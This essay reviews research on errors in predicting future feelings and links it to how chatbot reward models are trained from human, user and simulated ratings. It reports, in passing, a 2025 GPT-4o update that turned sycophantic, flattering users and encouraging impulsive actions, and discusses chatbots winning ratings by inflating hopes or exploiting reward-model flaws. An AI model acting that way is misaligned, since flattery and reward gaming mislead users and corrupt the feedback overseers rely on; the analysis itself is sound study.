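# Systematic errors in predicting future feelings and what they mean for learned reward

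## Where do predicted feelings enter the training of AI systems?

An affective forecast is a prediction of how someone will feel after a future event. People make these forecasts constantly, because choosing a job, a spouse or a car depends partly on how good or bad each would feel. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and economists have tested them by asking people what they expect to feel, then asking what they do feel after the event. *Affective Forecasting*, a short 2005 review by Wilson and Gilbert, concluded that people are good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but worse at predicting how strongly they will feel and for how long. The usual mistake is to overestimate both, which psychologists call the impact bias.

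Predictions of future feelings now also help train AI systems. Companies train chatbots using scores for the quality of their answers, and these scores are partly based on guesses about how an answer will leave its reader feeling. The guesses may come from paid raters, users, or other language models. If they tend to err in the same direction, the scores may too, and training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well.

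### Predicted, experienced and remembered feeling

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot which laptop to buy, takes its advice and uses the laptop for two years. Before she orders it, she expects to be delighted, and this is her predicted feeling. Typing on it on an ordinary day, she is mildly content and would say so if asked. This is her experienced feeling, which is what a person reports feeling when the event has happened. Two years later, a friend asks whether the laptop was any good, and she remembers the afternoon it crashed before a deadline. Her answer gives her remembered feeling.

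The standard terms for this come from Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?* They call the pleasure or distress of a moment "instant utility", the later verdict on an episode "remembered utility", and a belief about future pleasure "predicted utility". All of these differ from "decision utility", the weight an outcome carries in a choice, which economists infer from what people pick. Their example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and they have the same decision utility even though only one of them hurts him.

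People with healthy memories do something similar. In an experiment that Kahneman and his co-authors describe, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial. In another, they did the same for 60 seconds, then kept the hand in for 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter trial and more. Their memory of the pain roughly matched the average of the worst moment and the last moment, and duration had almost no effect on it. So people's judgments after an experience may not accurately reflect what it was like.

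What would a clean record be? Under a few assumptions (for instance, that adding a stretch of neutral time changes nothing, and that making any moment better never makes the whole worse), Kahneman and colleagues prove that the total has to be a sum over time:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the feeling at moment t, and v is a function that converts reported feelings into values and never falls as the feeling improves. A neutral moment counts as zero. The value of Ruth's two years with the laptop is the area under a curve, and any single rating she gives, before or after, has to represent that whole area.

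The proof applies only to cases where a separate value judgement has already made experienced feeling the standard, so it does not establish that feelings are what counts. Many requests to a chatbot fall outside those cases. For example, someone who asks for help with a bug wants it fixed, regardless of how they feel afterwards.

### How judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. The classic description is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. After some initial training on example answers, the procedure has three steps.

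In the first step, people compare outputs. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them prompts with four to nine candidate answers each, and had them rank the answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

Step two fits a reward model, a model trained on human or AI judgements to give a score to an AI system's output. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

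P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives them the scores r(A) and r(B), which have no unit. The probability that a rater picks A over B is modelled as P = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point for A gives about 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives about 95 percent. Engineers fit the model to the raters' choices by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, which adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices the raters actually made.

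The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of the probabilities. OpenAI's engineers used this freedom to shift the scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged zero.

Step three trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, write the quantity that training tries to raise, on average, as

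r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the system now in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the starting model would have given it. If the two probabilities agree, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The number β sets the price of moving away. The penalty is there because a reward model is only reliable on text resembling what its raters saw, and an unrestrained system tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

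None of these steps tests whether the raters were right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, warned that good results with the same pool of raters show that the model has learned to fit their judgements, but don't show whether those judgements capture what matters.

### Three places where a forecast gets in

Hired raters have to imagine the user. About four in five of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from customers, so the contractors were mostly judging answers meant for strangers. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to ask which answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help. To decide, a contractor has to imagine being in the user's situation and how each answer would affect them. That effect involves hardly any feeling when the prompt asks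 for a summary of an article, but it is mostly a feeling when the user mentions feeling down, as in one of OpenAI's sample prompts.

OpenAI at first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. It asked instead about things visible in the text, such as sexual content or insults to a protected group. Contractors still ranked the answers overall, which involves a less explicit guess about effects. In 2022, probably little of that guess concerned feelings, since 3.9 percent of the prompts in one annotated test set asked for advice. The share has likely grown since. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) described people turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier.

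**A user rates advice before living with it.** Ruth knows her own situation, so nobody has to imagine it for her. But she presses the thumbs-up button when the conversation ends, before the laptop arrives. At that point she can report only what Liang and colleagues call her "foresight value," the benefit she expects given what she believes. Some of those beliefs came from the chatbot, so it can get a better rating either by giving her better advice or by raising her hopes, and the thumbs-up doesn't show which it did.

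Companies have trained on signals of this sort. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built at Meta to predict whether a user will put a heart on an answer. Users do this for about 0.1 percent of messages, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which a tenth had hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts. This is strong evidence that the model can predict hearts, but there is less evidence that hearts measure lasting benefit. Users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be active in the second week, but people come back for many reasons. The researchers concluded that the heart model, used alone, would give too much weight to something narrow, mainly a positive tone.

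Training data record a heart as a 1 whether it reflects a feeling the user has already had or a prediction of one. When someone puts a heart on a birthday poem, the heart records an experienced feeling, because the poem has already had much of its effect. A heart on a product recommendation reflects the user's prediction of how they will feel about the product later.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, among several other changes. The model became markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The small group of users who tested the update before launch had seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the launch and, in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term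 feedback. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The episode also doesn't show that users mispredicted their feelings, since they may have enjoyed the flattery as much as they expected to.

**A language model simulates the user's emotion.** In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, a language model plays a user with a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the chatbot in training, the simulator reasons about how the reply would make this user feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The dialogue lasts at most ten turns, and the final score divided by 100 becomes the reward, without any rating from a person. An emotion reward is a reward equal to the emotion that a simulated or real user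 is judged to feel.

Later systems use more detailed rewards. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026) tracks how upset the user is and how willing they are to engage, and training uses both the final state and the change after each turn. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) continues the simulated conversation for one to three turns after a candidate reply and rewards the improvement over those turns, so a reply that soothes the user at once but backfires two messages later gets less credit. This reward covers more than a single turn but nothing after the conversation ends, so it doesn't take Ruth's two years into account.

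When Wang and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable", they mean that one can inspect the reasoning steps behind each score, not that a person in that situation confirmed the feeling. They do cite a correlation between the scores and an established questionnaire on relationship quality. Bo and colleagues asked human annotators whether the outputs of their own simulator were reasonable. This check is useful, but an annotator who judges whether a simulated person would feel relieved is also making an affective forecast.

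### Outcome error and feeling error

Ruth's laptop can disappoint her in two ways. If the chatbot told her that it charges in half an hour and it turns out to have no fast charging, she was wrong about what would happen, which is an outcome error. If the laptop is exactly as described but she barely notices it after two weeks, she made a feeling error, because she mispredicted how the laptop would make her feel. Wilson and Gilbert illustrate outcome errors with a future dog owner who pictures a companion that fetches the newspaper and gets one that chews shoes. The impact bias, by contrast, occurs even when people know what the event will involve.

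The two errors add up to the whole gap between forecast and experience:

predicted − experienced = outcome error + feeling error

To separate the two errors, we need to know what Ruth would have predicted had she known the facts. Suppose she predicts 8 out of 10 while she believes in the fast charging, but would have predicted 3 had she known the truth. A month later, having got used to charging overnight, she reports 7. Her outcome error is 8 − 3 = 5, her feeling error is 3 − 7 = −4, and the total gap is just 1. These invented figures show why the errors need separate treatment. If someone corrects the false claim before Ruth gives her rating, the outcome error disappears, but her forecast drops from 8 to 3, further from the 7 she will come to feel. The corrected rating is still better for teaching a chatbot not to invent features, though it is a worse measure of her later contentment.

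Experiments differ in which error they can detect. Liang and colleagues test chatbots in a simulated shop that sells laptops and other goods, some of which lack a feature the customer requires. Their measure of true benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price at which the shop offers that feature divided by the price the customer paid. Because this measure does not include feelings, a gap between it and the ratings cannot reveal a feeling error. With emotion rewards, errors in the score are mostly feeling errors, because the simulated user reacts to the chatbot's reply and the simulator has the full text of that reply, which leaves little room for error about what happened. A hired rater, who judges on behalf of someone else, can make both kinds of error.

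A reward model trained on forecasts of feelings may reproduce their errors. If raters overestimate how much pleasure a certain kind of advice will bring, the fitted scores for that advice will be too high. An error that raises the scores of both answers equally would cancel out, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. The reward model may also add errors of its own. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted about 70 percent of the choices made by contractors they had not been trained on, so even a reward model trained on perfect forecasts would misjudge some answers. Step three would then push the chatbot towards the answers that the reward model overrates.

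## What errors do people make when they predict their feelings?

The impact bias has two parts. Intensity bias is overestimating how strong a future feeling will be at a given moment, and durability bias is overestimating how long it will last. Much of the research on durability bias starts from Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998). *Immune Neglect* reports their six studies, which involved more than a thousand people. Three studies looked at events in people's real lives, and three looked at small misfortunes that the researchers staged in a laboratory.

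### Break-ups, tenure and a lost election

In the break-up study, 532 students on an introductory psychology course at the University of Texas rated how happy they were "these days" on a scale from 1 to 7, early in the autumn semester. The 194 who had never been through a break-up averaged 5.27, and they predicted an average of 3.89 for two months after one. But the 36 students who had broken up with someone in the past two months averaged 5.42, so they were no less happy than those who had never had a break-up. The other 302, whose break-ups were less recent, averaged 5.46.

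The students predicted their feelings about starting a relationship more accurately. Those without a partner averaged 5.17 and predicted that six months into a relationship they would average 5.79. Students in a relationship averaged 5.91 if it was at most six months old and 5.71 if it was older, so the single students' predictions were about right.

A weakness of this comparison is that the students who made the forecasts were not the ones who reported the feelings. Some forecasters may never have had a break-up because they knew they would take it badly and so stayed with their partners. The forecasters also probably imagined being left, while some of the 36 who had been through a break-up had presumably ended the relationship themselves.

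Gilbert and colleagues compared predicted and reported happiness after decisions about tenure, the permanent post for which American universities consider their assistant professors after some years. They wrote to the current assistant professors in the university's liberal arts departments, except psychology, and to everyone who had gained or failed to gain tenure there in the previous ten years. The 33 current assistant professors who replied predicted how happy they would be in each of the ten years after the decision, both if they gained tenure and if they were refused it. The former assistant professors reported how happy they were now, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

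| Outcome and time since the decision | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure, years 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 (25 people) |
| No tenure, years 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 4.71 (7 people) |
| Tenure, years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 (22 people) |
| No tenure, years 6 to 10 | 4.97 | 5.23 (13 people) |

For the first five years, the assistant professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about two and a half points, but people who had been granted tenure and people who had been refused it differed by about half a point. The forecasts for later years were accurate. Only seven people who had recently been refused tenure replied, so the study can't establish that losing tenure has no effect on how people feel. The half-point difference may well be real, but the data support the conclusion that the assistant professors expected a much larger one.

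In the third study, the same people predicted their feelings and later reported them. A researcher stopped 57 voters as they left a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George W. Bush, had predicted that their happiness would be 4.07 if she lost. They reported 5.33, slightly above the 5.00 they had reported on election day. Bush's supporters were about as happy as they had expected to be.

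Gilbert and colleagues pooled the three studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 for bad events and roughly 0.1 or less for good ones, on a correlation scale where 0 means no bias. They called the error a durability bias, although a single forecast for a later date can't distinguish errors about duration from errors about strength. A student who expects to be miserable two months after a break-up may be overestimating the first shock, the time it takes to wear off, or both. Some of the gap may also come from how researchers word the two questions.

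### Six reasons to expect feelings to last

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes of durability bias. One is misconstrual, or imagining the wrong event. "Going blind" might mean losing one's sight slowly through a congenital defect or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire, and people who picture one version tend to forget the others. In the terms used for Ruth's laptop, misconstrual is an outcome error, while the other five causes are ways to make a feeling error.

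People also hold wrong theories about what particular events feel like. Gilbert and colleagues cite evidence that North Americans greatly overestimate the distress women feel before menstruation. Such a belief can survive experience because people remember their past emotions poorly.

People distort some forecasts because believing them is pleasant or useful at the time. An engaged couple may enjoy believing that marriage will be bliss, and a student may frighten himself into revising by imagining that a failed algebra test would ruin his life. Errors can also arise without a motive, through undercorrection. When people are asked how they would feel a week after losing a job, they may first imagine the moment they get the news and then adjust too little for the week that has passed. Since feelings are usually strongest at the start, they overestimate how strongly they would feel a week later.

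The fifth cause is focalism, which means thinking only about the event and forgetting whatever else will be on one's mind. A mother who imagines her life seven years after the death of a child thinks about the death, and not about her other child's school play or a new project at work, though such things will take up much of her attention by then.

Gilbert and colleagues set out to test the last cause, immune neglect, which is the failure to foresee how much one will cope with and reinterpret a bad event. After a setback, people find excuses, decide that they never wanted the thing anyway, or dismiss the person who judged them as incompetent. The researchers call these habits the psychological immune system. The habits work best unnoticed, because an excuse gives little comfort once a person recognises it as one, and this may be why people leave these habits out of their forecasts.

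Immune neglect applies only to bad events because people do this kind of work only to ease bad feelings. They don't normally try to improve a good mood, and trying tends to spoil it. People who fail to foresee this work will therefore overestimate their misery but not their joy. The lopsided results of the first three studies fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler idea that losing a partner or a job is a bigger event than gaining one.

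The pleasure of good events fades faster than people expect, for a related reason. Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which students in a library unexpectedly received a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, they were in a better mood if the card's text made it hard to work out why they had got the money. Other students predicted that the card with the clear explanation would please them more. People quickly explain pleasant surprises to themselves, which makes the surprises seem ordinary. This differs from immune neglect because it involves no defence against pain, but in both cases people fail to anticipate something their minds will do.

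### Rejection by one judge or by three

To isolate immune neglect, Gilbert and colleagues used events that differed in how easily people could explain them away. In the clearest of their three laboratory studies, 91 women applied for what they believed was a $25 job testing products. Each read her answers to 15 questions into a microphone, supposedly to business students in the next room.

Half of the women learned that one student would decide alone whether to hire them, based on questions that seemed barely relevant. The others learned that a panel of three would reject them only if all three independently found them unfit, and their question sheet explained why each question mattered. Everyone then received a rejection letter.

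Before the letter came, 39 of the women predicted how they would feel. They expected their happiness to drop by about two points on a ten-point scale, whether a panel or a single judge rejected them, and to be just as low ten minutes later. Right after the letter, it actually dropped by 0.68 points for women rejected by the panel and 0.40 for those rejected by the single judge. Ten minutes later, the panel group was 1.26 points below its starting level, while the single-judge group was back at exactly its starting level. The women in the single-judge group could blame the judge, and they had not foreseen that this would help.

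The abstract of *Immune Neglect* describes such forecasts as "overly and equally enduring", which are two different mistakes. Someone who overestimates the pain of every disappointment by the same amount can still predict which of two will hurt more. The women in this study predicted the same reaction to rejections that turned out to feel different, so they could not tell which would hurt more.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because the overall test of the pattern fell short of significance (p = 0.18). Gilbert and colleagues relied instead on a narrower comparison that they had planned in advance. Their other two laboratory studies had similar results, though. In one, students with a high opinion of themselves received an unflattering personality verdict. Five minutes later, they felt better if the verdict came from a computer program (5.31 out of 7) than if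 two clinicians had agreed on it (3.80), but forecasters' predictions for the two cases did not differ reliably. Some groups in that study had only five people. In the other study, women read a newspaper story about a baby's accidental death. Forecasters expected to be about equally upset whether the caretaker was careless or blameless, but readers became less upset when the caretaker was careless.

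Misconstrual and focalism can't easily explain these results, because the forecasters knew the details of the event and nothing else notable happened in the few minutes before they reported their feelings. The women rejected for the job also felt better than predicted from the first minute, which looks like intensity bias as well as durability bias.

### Football fans and the rest of the week

In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) tested focalism by studying college football fans. To find out how games actually affect fans, they asked 263 at the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech to rate their general happiness on a Monday or Tuesday over five weeks. Whether their team had won or lost on Saturday made no reliable difference to the ratings. Some fans also wrote down what they had been thinking about that day. Of 283 entries after weekends with a game, three mentioned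 the game.

About two months before Virginia played North Carolina in 1996, 27 Virginia fans predicted how happy they would be on the days after a win and after a loss. Some of them, chosen at random, first completed a "diary" that the researchers presented as part of another study. These fans estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as going to class, eating and seeing friends, on the Monday after the game. Then they wrote down what they would probably be doing in each hour of that day.

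Virginia won, and fans without the diary, who had predicted that they would be 1.43 points happier than usual the next day on a nine-point scale, were 0.14 points less happy than usual. Those with the diary had predicted a gain of 0.08 points and ended up 0.54 below their usual level. The diary therefore cut the average error from 1.57 points to 0.62, about three-fifths, though this figure is rough because there were so few fans. A direct test of whether the error had shrunk gave p = 0.10, meaning that a difference this large would occur about one time in ten if the diary had no effect. The diary also made predictions for the following days more moderate in an earlier study of 88 fans, who gave forecasts but no later reports.

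The diary seems to work by making people realise that their minds will be elsewhere, even when it doesn't remind them of other feelings, such as the tedium of studying, that would cancel out the joy of a win. Wilson and colleagues tested this by having students imagine a fatal space shuttle accident. A diary that listed only neutral activities, such as cooking, moderated their forecasts as much as one that mixed pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities. Students in both diary groups also expected to think about the accident less. Wilson and colleagues doubted that the exercise would moderate forecasts about winning the lottery or becoming paralysed as much.

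People make the same mistake about other people's lives. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, call it the focusing illusion, in which people who judge a whole while attending to one part give that part too much weight. They surveyed 1,993 students in California and the Midwest. Some rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5, and the others estimated the satisfaction of a student with similar values and interests at another university. After adjustment for the make-up of the samples, the students' own ratings differed between the regions by 0.01 points. But Midwesterners expected Californians to be 0.57 points more satisfied, and Californians expected a gap of 0.64. Californians liked their winters far more than Midwesterners liked theirs, but the weather counted for little when they judged their lives as a whole.

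The contractors who rank a chatbot's answers have a similar task, since they read about one problem and see nothing else of the user's week. Knowing someone in the situation being judged may help. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of paraplegics. Students who had never met a paraplegic guessed that 43 percent of those moods were bad and 32 percent good, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20 percent bad and 53 percent good.

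### When people predict too little

People also underestimate some future feelings. Those who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and heroin users who have just injected underestimate how badly they will crave the drug once they are without it. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) attribute such mistakes to projection bias. They argue that people know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how much. They cite similar findings for pain, thirst, fear and sexual arousal.

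Their best illustration is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery in a week's time. The workers chose either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and the snack would arrive at one of the same two times of day. This is the share who picked an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar:

| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
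|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers did allow for how hungry they would be, but their present hunger leaked into the choice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe the error with a simple formula:

predicted utility = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

Here u(c, s) is the enjoyment that a person in state s gets from consuming c. The person is in state s′ when predicting and state s when consuming. α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the forecast is correct. If α is 1, the person assumes that their tastes will not change.

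We can roughly estimate its size by treating the percentages as measures of enjoyment and assuming that workers whose present and future hunger matched chose according to their true preferences. Workers who were full but would be hungry later should then have gone from 26 to 78 percent, a rise of 52 points. They reached only 56 percent, which is 22 points short and gives an α of about 0.4. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for hungry workers choosing for after lunch.

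Projection also affects guesses about other people. In an experiment with coffee mugs, people who had just received one wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Even when offered a reward for guessing the other side's price correctly, owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups moved only a little over halfway from their own price to the right answer. If this carries over to rating, a contractor at a desk will tend to underestimate how much a user in pain or panic wants relief.

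Projection bias can also produce overestimates. Healthy people rate the quality of life on long-term kidney dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rate their own at 0.56. Healthy people judge dialysis by their current tastes, which have not adapted to it. The bias therefore makes people overestimate the misery of a lasting condition they would adapt to, as well as underestimate the cravings they would have in a passing state they are not in now. Focalism seems to explain less of the dialysis gap. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which exercises meant to widen people's focus, similar in aim to the football diary, lowered healthy people's estimates even further. Getting them to think about adaptation sometimes helped.

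### Why experience does not cure the error

Most adults keep mispredicting how disappointments will feel, even though they have been through plenty of them. They can learn under the right conditions. When researchers had people with claustrophobia predict their fear of a small space and then enter it, the predictions improved within a few trials. Gilbert and colleagues point out that in ordinary life people seldom make a forecast precise enough to be plainly wrong, and that they avoid the things they expect to hate, so they never find out that those things were bearable. People correct underestimates faster, since someone who thinks a hot stove is cool will learn otherwise by touching it once.

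Faulty memory also makes these errors harder to notice. Earlier studies had found that people misremember the experience. Cyclists who enjoyed a trip less than they had expected, for example, later recalled enjoying it as much as they had expected. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, showed that people misremember the forecast as well. Before the 2005 Super Bowl, they asked Philadelphia Eagles fans how happy they would be five days after a defeat. The 19 fans in the analysis predicted an average of 3.95 out of 7. The Eagles lost, and the fans reported 4.89. When asked to recall their prediction, they gave an average of 4.47, which made their error look less than half as large as it was.

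The same thing happened with 73 supporters of John McCain after he lost the 2008 presidential election, whether they recalled their forecast before or after reporting their current feelings. People seem to infer what they predicted from how they feel now. To test this, Meyvis and colleagues played music to 52 students while asking how happy they had once expected to be if Barack Obama won the Democratic nomination. Students who heard a sombre piece by Mahler recalled an expected happiness of 5.54 out of 9, compared with 6.75 for those who heard cheerful Mozart.

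One study tested whether the faulty memory stops people from learning. In it, 40 students named an important purchase they were considering and predicted that making it would leave them much happier at the end of the semester. Making the purchase had no detectable effect on their happiness. Students who remembered their predictions fairly well then lowered their general belief in the lasting effect of purchases by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Those who misremembered their predictions badly lowered it by 0.27 points, which could be chance.

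The more direct test used jellybeans. Participants predicted how much their enjoyment of a middling flavour would depend on whether they had just eaten their favourite or least favourite one. They expected a difference of 34.5 millimetres on a rating line, but when they ate the sweets a month later, the difference was 8.9 millimetres. Some then saw their original forecast sheet again, supposedly because it happened to be in their folder. Everyone then made the same kind of prediction about ice cream. Those who had seen the sheet predicted an effect 31.8 points smaller than they had first predicted for jellybeans, compared with 11.9 points smaller for the rest.

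That contrast somewhat overstates the reminder's effect. The averages imply that the reminded group started with larger forecasts, about 41 against 30, and so had more room to lower them. But their final forecasts were also lower, about 9 against 18, and close to what people had actually experienced.

Meyvis and colleagues suspect that a false memory could even help someone who has to predict exactly the same experience again, because the forecast they remember is closer to how they felt than the one they made. A contractor who rates answers for a living doesn't get this help, because they make thousands of forecasts about different people and normally receive no reports of how any of them felt a month later. Years of practice may therefore make the ratings faster and more consistent without making them more accurate about feelings. If a company did send contractors such reports, the jellybean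 study suggests showing each one next to the contractor's original rating, because many contractors would otherwise probably remember having predicted roughly what the report said.

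## How much of the error remains when the measurement is questioned?

Most experiments on the impact bias compare the answers to two different questions. In the tenure study, for instance, the forecasters imagined the tenure decision, but the former assistant professors reported how happy they were "these days", without being asked about tenure. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argued that this procedure makes people look worse at forecasting than they are. Someone who has just imagined losing a job will probably take "how happy will you feel?" to mean "how happy will you feel about losing it?" The later question covers everything else in life as well. Part of the measured bias would then be the difference between how people feel about an event and how they feel in general, and they might know both quite well.

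How people feel in general can differ a lot from how they feel about a particular event. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries a few months before and a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their entries were no gloomier afterwards, but when researchers asked how they felt about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. A forecast of lasting distress would therefore count as an error if checked against the diaries, but not if checked against the answers about the attacks.

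### An election and an exam

Levine and colleagues tested their idea on undergraduates in California, Texas and Washington, DC. Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, they asked the students to imagine that Barack Obama had won a few days earlier. A random half predicted how happy they would feel "in general", and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his election. One to three days after Obama won, the researchers again randomly assigned each student either a general question or one about the election. They analysed the answers of the 394 students who had a favourite, 238 of whom preferred Obama and 156 John McCain.

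The wording barely affected the forecasts. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters predicted a happiness of 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the election, and McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. But the wording of the later question greatly changed the size of the error, measured here by Hedges's g, the gap between the average forecast and the average report divided by the typical spread of the answers. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Among students who reported their general happiness, Obama's supporters had overestimated their joy (g = 0.48) and McCain's supporters had overestimated their gloom (g = 1.44). Among students who reported how they felt about the election, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as predicted (g = 0.05), and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than predicted (g = 0.17).

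Forecasts also correlated at 0.89 with later feelings about the election, but at only 0.30 with later feelings in general. The first figure is high partly because it pools Obama's and McCain's supporters, and it takes no self-knowledge to predict that Obama's supporters will be happier about his victory. If the reports were spread out about as much as the forecasts, that difference between the camps would alone produce a correlation of about 0.55. But students must also have predicted differences within each camp fairly well to reach 0.89.

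A harder problem is that people may answer "How happy do you feel about Obama being elected?" with an opinion instead of a feeling. A McCain supporter who is cheerfully eating lunch can truthfully answer "not at all". Levine and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking students what emotion they were feeling right then in response to the election, but it is hard to know whether students separated that emotion from their opinion. Opinions are usually stable over a few weeks, so if students reported those, their forecasts would look very accurate.

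To find out how people understand the general question, Levine and colleagues asked 200 other students to imagine that their candidate had won the 2012 election. Those who predicted how happy they would feel in general then chose between paired descriptions of what the question had meant. In one pair, 75 percent thought it meant how they would feel when the result came to mind, rather than for most of the day. In the other, 81 percent thought it meant their feelings about the election rather than their overall mood. Students who misread the question also predicted about 0.7 points more happiness. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions about the election shared more words with the question, which may have drawn some students to them.

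If misreading the question inflates the bias, a clearer question should shrink it. Two weeks before a psychology exam, 181 students predicted how happy they would be in general in the week after they learned their grade, if it was lower than, equal to or higher than they expected. About half first predicted how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Because these students had already described their feelings about the grade, they had less reason to think the general question was asking about those feelings again.

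Most students were overconfident, so 140 of them got a lower grade than they expected. These are their averages on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Question | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| In general, asked in the usual way | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| In general, after the two extra questions | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| About the grade | 4.34 | 4.04 |

The extra questions cut the overestimate from 1.94 points to 0.63, so about a third of the error remained. When students predicted and reported their feelings about the grade itself, there was no reliable error.

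It is less clear that the extra questions worked by correcting a misreading. In a follow-up with 163 students, they reduced the share who misread the general question from 63 to 39 percent on one pair of descriptions and from 57 to 32 percent on the other. They also raised predicted happiness after a bad grade by 1.46 points. But in their statistical analysis, Levine and colleagues attributed only 0.14 points of that increase to the change in how students said they had read the question. Perhaps two multiple-choice items are a poor measure of what people understood, or perhaps the extra questions mainly helped in another way, such as by making students consider whether a grade would affect their mood at all.

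### The argument over 84 studies

Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 forecasting studies with 9,870 participants, published up to the end of 2010. They sorted the studies by whether researchers had asked people about their feelings in general or about the event, and by whether they had asked immediately or after a delay. The average overestimate, again measured by g, was large in only one of the four groups:

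| Question about actual feelings | Immediately after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 estimate was reliably different from zero. Levine and colleagues concluded that people predict fairly accurately how they will feel while thinking about an event, whether because it has just happened or because someone asks about it. But there is little evidence on delayed questions about an event. The 0.37 estimate comes from seven studies, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.78, which is compatible with both no bias and a large one.

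Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, replied that the analysis left out many studies that contradicted its claim. They also objected to how it classified studies, merged conditions meant to have opposite effects, and coded some results. Once these errors were corrected, they wrote, the claim was clearly not supported.

One of Wilson and Gilbert's objections was that Levine and colleagues had counted any pause as a delay, even two minutes or a couple of filler questions. They thought people must still have the event in mind after so short a time. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) responded in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* with a new experiment modelled on Gilbert's earlier study of a newspaper story about a child's death. The 94 people who had seen only a summary predicted how bad the full story would make them feel, averaging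 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who reported their feelings immediately after reading it averaged 4.33. Those who first answered the two filler questions from the earlier study, about how well written and how absorbing the story was, averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

So a short distraction can produce much of what looks like a forecasting error, which supports the way Levine and colleagues classified the studies. The experiment is weaker evidence that immediate forecasts are accurate. Forecasters still overestimated by 0.59 points. Levine and colleagues treated this as no significant bias because p was 0.16 after correction for multiple comparisons, but it would have been about 0.04 without the correction.

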